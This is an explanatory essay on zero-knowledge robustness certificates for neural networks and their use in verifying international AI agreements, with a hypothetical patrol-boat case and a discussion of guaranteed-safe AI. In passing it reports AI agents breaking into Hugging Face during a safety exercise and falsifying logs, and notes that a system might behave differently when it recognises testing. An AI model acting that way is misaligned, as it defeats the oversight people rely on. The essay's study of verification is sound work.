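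The owner must respond to every selected input with either a proof or an admission that it has none, and the checker counts a missing response as a failure. Under these rules, the text-detection network would get a success rate of around 3%, no matter how many certificates its owner could produce for other inputs.

Random sampling often misses rare problems. If a condition affects one patient in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of including nobody with it. A checker who cares about that condition has to add patients who have it and report their results separately from those of the random sample.

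### Claims that a box cannot express

A box describes small, independent changes to pixels well, but many other harmless changes to an image fall outside it. Cullen and colleagues note that standard certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. If moving a digit one pixel to the right turns a black pixel white, any box that includes the shifted image must have ε = 1 and therefore contains every possible image.

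The parties can describe this particular change in another way. Under a common method of interpolation, moving an image by a fraction t of a pixel gives

(1 − t) × the original image + t × the image moved by one pixel.

This is linear in t, so they could add a public first layer that builds the image from t, and ask for a bound that holds for every t from 0 to 1. Pixel values are never negative, so a ReLU after this layer would leave them unchanged. CROWN could then handle the longer network as usual. Rotations, lighting changes and dirt on the lens would each need their own formula, and the certificate would cover only the changes whose formulas were included.

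Output bounds suit controllers better, because a controller's inputs are often a few physical quantities and a limit on its output can have a clear meaning, such as a maximum dose. The parties may not need test points, because they can divide the whole operating range into boxes and prove a bound for each. Cutting the ranges of five inputs into ten parts each gives 100,000 boxes. PANDA took about 37 seconds per proof for the lunar-lander network. At that speed, the proofs would take about 42 days on one core, or about ten hours on 100 cores. CROWN would probably fail on some boxes, which the owner would have to divide further.

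Someone still has to choose the right limit. For example, a cap on each dose doesn't cap the total over a day unless the network's inputs include earlier doses and the claim accounts for them.

Text is much harder to describe with boxes. A language model first converts words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and a robustness verifier works on a region around an embedding. But nearby embeddings need not belong to sentences with similar meanings. *NLP Verification* (2024), the source of the SafeNLP benchmark, calls this the embedding gap. In one of its examples, a network is certified to classify every sentence in a region as asking whether the user is talking to a human. If the embedding function places an unrelated sentence in that region, the certificate guarantees that the network will misclassify it. The function can't be inverted, so it is hard to work out which sentences a region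 contains. A paraphrase of the original question may also lie outside the region, where the certificate doesn't apply.

In a claim such as "this model does not help anyone build a weapon", neither the set of inputs nor the condition on the outputs has a mathematical definition. The inputs would have to cover every relevant request in any wording or language, including requests split into innocent-looking parts. The output condition C·f(x) ≤ u limits weighted sums of the model's scores for the next token, but whether an answer is helpful depends on the meaning of the whole text and on what the reader already knows.

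A developer could train a second network to score how dangerous an answer is, then try to prove that the score stays below a limit. That would replace the original claim with one about the second network's scores. If the second network scores a dangerous answer below the limit, the proof can be valid even though the model gives that answer.

### Linking the certificate to the running network

An owner could commit to a robust network, obtain certificates for it, and then use a different one to answer customers' queries. A robustness proof can't reveal this, because it concerns only the committed weights.

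The owner can use proofs of inference to show that an answer came from the committed network. Luck and colleagues describe a process in which an auditor approves the commitment and customers then receive proofs that their answers are consistent with it. The robustness proof and the inference proofs have to use exactly the same weights. PANDA's larger tests, for example, use weights rounded to 14 bits, so an inference system that rounded them differently would prove something about a slightly different network.

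Proving every answer before releasing it would be slow. South and colleagues propose releasing the answer immediately and proving it later, or proving only the answers that customers challenge. Suppose an owner secretly uses another network for 1% of answers, and those answers differ from the committed network's. With 300 random challenges, the chance of catching at least one substituted answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The owner can't cheat only on the answers that will go unchallenged, because it gives its answers before it knows which ones will be challenged. Answers that nobody challenges are never proved, so customers can rely only on the chance that random challenges would expose cheating.

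An inference proof also doesn't establish how the owner computed the answer. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) found that an inference proof can pass when trivial weights reduce a large declared network's computation to that of a much smaller one. A certificate for an input can therefore be valid without showing that the network is as large or capable as its owner claims.

Updates create another gap, because new weights need a new commitment and the old certificates don't apply to them. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) presents zero-knowledge proofs that an update to a committed network stayed within stated limits. One type of limit caps the rank of the change to each weight matrix. A change has rank at most r if it is the sum of r matrices, each formed by multiplying a column by a row. LoRA, a popular method for adapting large models, makes low-rank changes.

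To prove the limit, the party that made the update commits to the r columns and rows. It then shows that these columns and rows account for the difference between the old and new weights by comparing polynomials at a random point, much as PANDA does for matrix products. For matrices with up to 4,096 rows and columns, a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³.

A low-rank update can still change the network's behaviour completely. In the two-input example, the first layer's matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding the rank-one matrix with rows (0, −2) and (0, 2) swaps these rows. This swaps the two class scores for every input, so each certified answer becomes wrong. Shang and colleagues say their proofs enforce the form of an update but do not guarantee benign behaviour.

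A certificate can still hold after the weights change if the changes are small enough. In the same network with ε = 0.4, x₁ is at most 1.4 and x₂ at most 0.9. If no weight in the first layer changes by more than δ, each hidden neuron's input changes by at most 2.3δ, and the margin by at most 4.6δ. CROWN proved that the margin was at most −0.05, so the network remains robust if δ is no more than 0.01. In a deeper network, the effects of the changes can multiply from layer to layer, so δ may have to be far smaller.

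Shang and colleagues also offer a test meant to prove that an update's overall size is within a limit, using the update's projections in random directions. But their proof sketch treats an upper limit on the probability of a large projection as a lower limit, so it doesn't show that the test would catch an oversized update. The owner could instead give a range proof for the change in each weight. PANDA's largest network would need about 2.9 million of these, compared with roughly 45 million lookups in its robustness proof.

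## A certificate offered to a rival state

A state that receives a misleading certificate from a rival usually can't complain to a regulator or go to court, as a customer could, so a proof that doesn't rely on its producer's honesty should be especially valuable to it. The hypothetical case below tests that idea on a system small enough for existing methods.

State A operates uncrewed patrol boats near its sea boundary with State B. A small neural network on each boat reads three numbers: the distance to the boundary, the boat's speed and its heading. Its output is a command, the speed in metres per second at which the boat should move towards the boundary. A negative command moves the boat away. State A publishes a commitment to the weights and offers to prove that

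f(x) ≤ −2 for every reading x with a measured distance of 500 metres or less.

Suppose the network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, like the lunar-lander network in PANDA's tests. Cutting the ranges of distance and speed into 10 parts each, and the headings into 20, gives 2,000 boxes. At the speeds Zhong and colleagues measured, A would need about 20 hours on one processor core to produce the proofs, which would take up about 10 GB. B would need about 49 minutes to check them. These figures leave out masking and assume that CROWN succeeds on every box. If the cryptography is secure and the rounding is sound, B then knows that the bound holds for the committed weights.

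### From the command to the boat

B wants the boats to stay on A's side of the boundary, and a bound on the command doesn't establish that. The two states also need a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the boat and its surroundings behave. A simple one has four assumptions:

- The measured distance is wrong by at most 50 metres.
- Wind and current push the boat towards the boundary at no more than 2 metres per second.
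- The boat never moves faster than 15 metres per second.
- The network issues a command every second, and the boat obeys within 10 seconds.

When a boat comes within 450 metres of the boundary, its measured distance is at most 500 metres. Within a second, the network outputs a command to move away at 2 metres per second or more, and the boat carries out the command within another 10 seconds. In those 11 seconds the boat travels at most 165 metres, so it is at least 285 metres from the boundary. After that, its own motion at least cancels the current, so it gets no closer.

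None of these four assumptions is part of the zero-knowledge proof. If the current reaches 3 metres per second, a boat that follows its command exactly can drift across the boundary in under five minutes, even though the proof remains valid. The same can happen if someone jams the satellite navigation and shifts the measured position by more than 335 metres.

The states therefore have to negotiate the specification together, and cryptography doesn't help them do that. B can measure the current and use radar to measure the boats' top speed, but only A knows how quickly the boats respond to a command, so B would probably ask for sea trials. B would also want a stricter limit than −2 as a safety margin, which A would resist because its boats would then have to leave the area faster.

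### Auditing the software

B has to trust the list of constraints and the program that checks proofs against them. One missing constraint could let the checking program accept a false bound, and if A found such a gap, it would have a reason to keep quiet. B doesn't have to trust the program that A uses to produce the proofs, because soundness holds whatever program A runs.

The constraints contain no secrets, so both states can read them, and B can write its own checking program. B can also train a network that breaks the bound and try to forge a proof for it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that both sides can inspect code down to the byte and design it to retain only the agreed result. A human inspector can't guarantee this, because people remember what they see.

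Some proof systems also rely on public parameters that people generate from secret random numbers, and anyone who knew all those numbers could forge proofs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* describes one set of parameters that more than 75 participants generated together. Those parameters are safe if at least one participant was honest. B could insist on taking part in such a process, or ask for a system that needs no secret setup, such as Hyrax, the commitment scheme in PANDA.

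### What the offer reveals

B learns from the disclosed architecture that the network has about 4,350 weights and reads only three values. That is harmless here, but a controller with 40 inputs could reveal which sensors a boat carries, because the agreed region has to state a range for each input. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the exposure of architectures as a drawback of zero-knowledge proofs, since developers often treat architectures as highly sensitive. The systems that hide the architecture prove only ordinary runs of a network.

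The choice of boxes can also leak information. If CROWN fails on some boxes, A can cut them into smaller ones and try again, but B would learn from the pattern of cuts roughly where the command comes close to the limit. To avoid this, the states could agree on a fine grid in advance, which would require more proofs.

These leaks are small compared with those from traditional inspections. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a trade-off between transparency and security, because the access that shows compliance usually exposes other secrets. They note that a method that revealed only compliance might avoid the trade-off entirely. This is probably the best argument for using zero-knowledge proofs between states.

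### From the commitment to the fleet

B still has to confirm that the boats run the committed network. An inspector could choose boats at random and connect each one to a device that both states trust. The device would read the weights from the boat's memory, compare them with the commitment, and display only "match" or "no match". If 4 of A's 40 boats carried a different network, inspecting 20 boats would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them.

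That result would hold only on the day of the inspection. The network is about 18 KB, so A could replace it by radio in seconds. A boat could also keep the committed weights in storage to show inspectors while a second network steered. To rule this out, B would have to examine the boat's electronics and software, which A may regard as military secrets. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

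Undeclared systems are harder still. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can easily demonstrate something it has, but has difficulty showing that it has nothing else. They describe three ways to reduce the problem: basing the agreement on declared objects, searching separately for omissions, and tracking an input in limited supply, such as computing power.

The first two could work for boats, which satellites can count. The search has a nuclear precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency uncovered undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). But tracking computing power wouldn't work for a network this small, which can run on almost any chip. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and they acknowledge that small systems may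 often be enough for narrow military purposes.

### When no proof arrives

Suppose the deadline passes and A has delivered proofs for 1,990 of the 2,000 boxes. The network may break the limit somewhere in the other ten, CROWN's bounds may be too loose there, or A may be refusing to cooperate. A can run a complete verifier in private to find out whether the network breaks the limit. B can't, because the network is hidden, and CROWN's failure on a box doesn't prove that the network breaks the limit there.

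If proofs are missing, B's suspicion should depend on how often compliant networks also fail to get them. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the network breaks the limit. If 30% of compliant networks also fail to get a complete set of proofs, the missing proofs raise that probability to 27%. If only 1% of compliant networks fail, it rises to 92%. An agreement can therefore make a missing proof stronger evidence of a violation by making such failures rare among compliant networks.

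For the boats, A can nearly eliminate them. It can add a final step to the network that replaces the original command f(x) with

cap − ReLU(cap − f(x)),

which equals f(x) or the cap, whichever is smaller. The cap is −2 when the measured distance is 500 metres or less, and higher further out. If A uses 0 as the lower line for this ReLU, as PANDA allows, CROWN's upper bound is at most −2 on every box, however loose its other bounds are. With this option available, A could hardly blame loose bounds for the missing proofs.

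Because of the cap, B may not need a zero-knowledge proof. If A publishes the final step, anyone can see that it keeps the command within the limit, and B only needs evidence that the boats use that step. A proof about secret weights is more useful for claims that no simple cap can enforce, such as the local robustness of a network that distinguishes warships from fishing boats.

A state that refuses to cooperate may still be following the rules. Harack and colleagues cite research on Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspections partly because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign enemies. A zero-knowledge proof weakens that excuse, because A can comply without opening its facilities or showing its weights. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat refusal as a violation in itself, or presume that the refusing state is hiding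 one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

They also suggest a series of responses to ambiguous findings, which the two states could adapt to the boats:

1. B asks for an explanation, and A tries again with smaller boxes or better lines.
2. B chooses random readings from the ten boxes, and A proves the network's command for each. One command above −2 would settle the matter, while a long run of good ones would make it unlikely that many readings there break the limit.
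3. A gives inspectors access that the agreement would normally rule out.
4. A keeps the boats in port until the investigation is over.
5. B imposes part of a penalty, so that A can't gain by accumulating small, ambiguous violations.

A simpler rule would forbid A from launching a boat until B has accepted all the proofs for its network. B would then never have to interpret a missing proof, and loose bounds would be a problem for A, which can tighten them. For boats already at sea, B would still have to decide how to respond.

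### Guaranteed-safe AI and its critics

The boat agreement is a small example of what David Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes an approach that uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a certificate that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proofs of this kind are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

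Their central point is that checking a proof takes very little skill, even if finding it took a great deal. The checker can therefore accept a valid proof from a rival state, or even from an AI system it doesn't trust. Tests provide weaker evidence because a capable system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Supporters can also change a system to make it easier to verify, rather than prove today's networks safe as they stand. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, and adding a cap to the boat's network follows the same principle.

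Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs apply to a mathematical model rather than to the physical world, where the dangers are. The boat's world model needs only four assumptions, and a strong current can invalidate it. For the harms that worry people most, a good model may be impossible to build. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effects in human bodies, which nobody can do in enough detail. Even a perfect theory would need accurate data about starting conditions, and much of that data is impossible to collect.

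Supporters can answer that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is conservative. If the states are unsure about the current, they can require −4 instead of −2, which keeps the boats safe in currents of up to 4 metres per second. Similarly, a DNA synthesis machine could make only sequences on an approved list, so nobody would have to predict what other sequences do.

This answer works when a system can cause harm only through a narrow channel, such as a speed command or a list of sequences, and the channel remains useful when restricted. A patrol boat meets both conditions, but a general-purpose language model doesn't. People use it to write, program and control other software, so a list of approved outputs would remove most of its value. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger for language models than for small controllers.

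### The same offer for a frontier language model

Now suppose that A offers B a proof that its most advanced language model won't help anyone attack B's infrastructure. Some steps from the boat agreement have no counterpart here, but others become easier:

| Step | Patrol boat | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to cover | Ranges for distance, speed and heading | No agreed description of all relevant requests |
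| Limit on outputs | A command of at most −2 | No formula for "helps an attack" |
| World model | Four measurable assumptions | No adequate model of what people and other software do with the outputs |
| Robustness verifier | CROWN | None that gives useful bounds at this scale |
| Commitment | Straightforward | Straightforward, though the weights take up far more space |
| Link to the running system | Inspections of military boats | Monitoring of data centres |
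| Undeclared systems | Can run on almost any chip | Need large numbers of specialised chips if used at scale |

Without the first four rows, A can commit to its model and prove how it answered particular questions, but it can't prove a limit that covers all the attacks B is worried about. A rule requiring such a proof before release would ban every frontier model, including the harmless ones.

How several systems behave together is also hard to certify. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An output bound limits what one network computes from one input, but a specification that ruled out this attack would also have to cover the messages between agents, the tools they used and the state of other people's computers.

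### Comparing an object with a reference

Nuclear arms control offers a way to avoid writing a specification. An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead can't look inside it, because the design is secret. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston propose comparing the object with a reference warhead without revealing the design of either.

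The host sends neutrons at each object, and an array of detectors counts those that pass through. These counts would normally form an image of the interior, so the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total. For example, if 1,800 neutrons should reach one detector and 3,100 another, the host preloads them with 3,200 and 1,900. Both end up at about 5,000, so the inspector sees a uniform pattern and learns nothing about the design.

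If a fake warhead lets 2,300 neutrons reach the first detector instead of 1,800, the total is 5,500 instead of 5,000. Random variation in a total of 5,000 is typically about 71, so an excess of 500 stands out. The host also randomises the preloads, because otherwise the variation at each detector would reveal how many neutrons had passed through.

A dishonest host might adjust one set of preloads to suit a fake, so the inspector randomly chooses which set to use with the reference and which with the other object. If the sets differ, there is at least a 50% chance that the wrong set goes with each object and exposes the fake. Repeating the test five times with fresh preloads raises the chance of catching the host to about 97%.

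The inspector also needs a genuine warhead as a reference, and can get one by choosing a warhead at random from a missile on active duty. A state is unlikely to fill its deployed missiles with fakes to deceive an inspector. The protocol then shows that the inspected object matches the reference, so nobody has to define what counts as a warhead.

States could apply the same idea to language models. They would test one model thoroughly, record its commitment, and later check that the models in use match it. The comparison is easier for software, because digital copies are exact and a commitment reveals any difference. But the agreement would be only as good as the original tests. A match also would not rule out other copies. A state that deletes a model may still have a copy elsewhere, whereas dismantling a warhead leaves it with one fewer.

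### What the proposals for AI agreements rely on

Most recent proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on physical control of computing hardware. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Inspection is most promising for the large models in those data centres, but robustness verifiers work worst on such models. They work best on small controllers, which are the hardest to inspect.

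Baker and colleagues divide the task into four parts. A state must show that its declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed, that these models have the required properties, that it has accounted for all the computing in its known data centres, and that it has no hidden ones. A zero-knowledge robustness proof helps with the second part, and proofs of training or of ordinary runs could help with the first. None of these proofs can reveal a hidden data centre. A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught. If B has only a 10% chance of finding a secret data centre, a stronger proof about the declared models barely improves B's overall chance of catching the cheating.

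For the other parts, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors could use the sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre has done and compare it with the declared total. They could also repeat a sample of the declared computations on hardware that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest using integer arithmetic so that the results match exactly.

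They give zero-knowledge proofs little weight, mainly because of an estimate that proving a language model's output takes 500,000 times as much computation as producing it. The estimate assumes that an 803-second proof covers a single token, while an ordinary run on the same kind of chip generates 668 tokens per second. If one proof covered 2,000 tokens, the ratio would fall to about 270. For Solberg's 2026 system, which doesn't yet hide the weights, it was at most 50. The objection that proofs take too much computation is therefore much weaker than it was in 2025, at least for ordinary runs. But more efficient proofs don't provide the missing specification or a robustness verifier for large models.

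*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more favourable, and suggests that zero-knowledge proofs could form the technical basis for checking compliance under multilateral oversight.

Harack proposes a different combination of cryptography and hardware. A state would run its AI systems on chips that produce commitments to the computations. Later, it would bring the underlying data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where the commitments would show whether the data were genuine. Agreed programs would then test the data and release only the results.

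Like SecureCROWN, this arrangement lets the inspecting state keep its tests secret. This secrecy matters even if nobody tries to cheat, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated a similar exchange with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They inspected the code together and ran it on data that each side kept private.

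But both sides would have to trust the hardware. The demonstration belongs to a family of methods that includes confidential computing, in which special chip features protect data while a program uses it. Harack considers confidential computing probably adequate for commercial models but warns that its designers didn't intend it to withstand a determined attack by a major power. The neutral data centre is meant to provide stronger protection, and he estimates that a complete system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

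The choice of rule remains a problem in all these proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, suggests that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Because AI safety is still too poorly understood for that, the report instead uses limits on the amount of computing in a training run. Inspectors can measure computing, but a limit on it only approximates a limit on danger. *Summary* (2026), from Scher and Thiergart's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists three things that inspectors need to know: where AI chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do.

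### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun talks that could eventually address such questions. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's September 2026 summit, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an important pathway for AI governance and said the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

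In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China AI dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Such exchanges could help the two governments agree on what should be proved about a model. They would need that agreement before either could offer the other a useful certificate.

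Experts who spoke to VOA expected a system for reporting incidents rather than comprehensive rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the current relationship allows. Even the patrol-boat agreement would require more, since A would have to negotiate limits on its military equipment and let B's inspectors on board.
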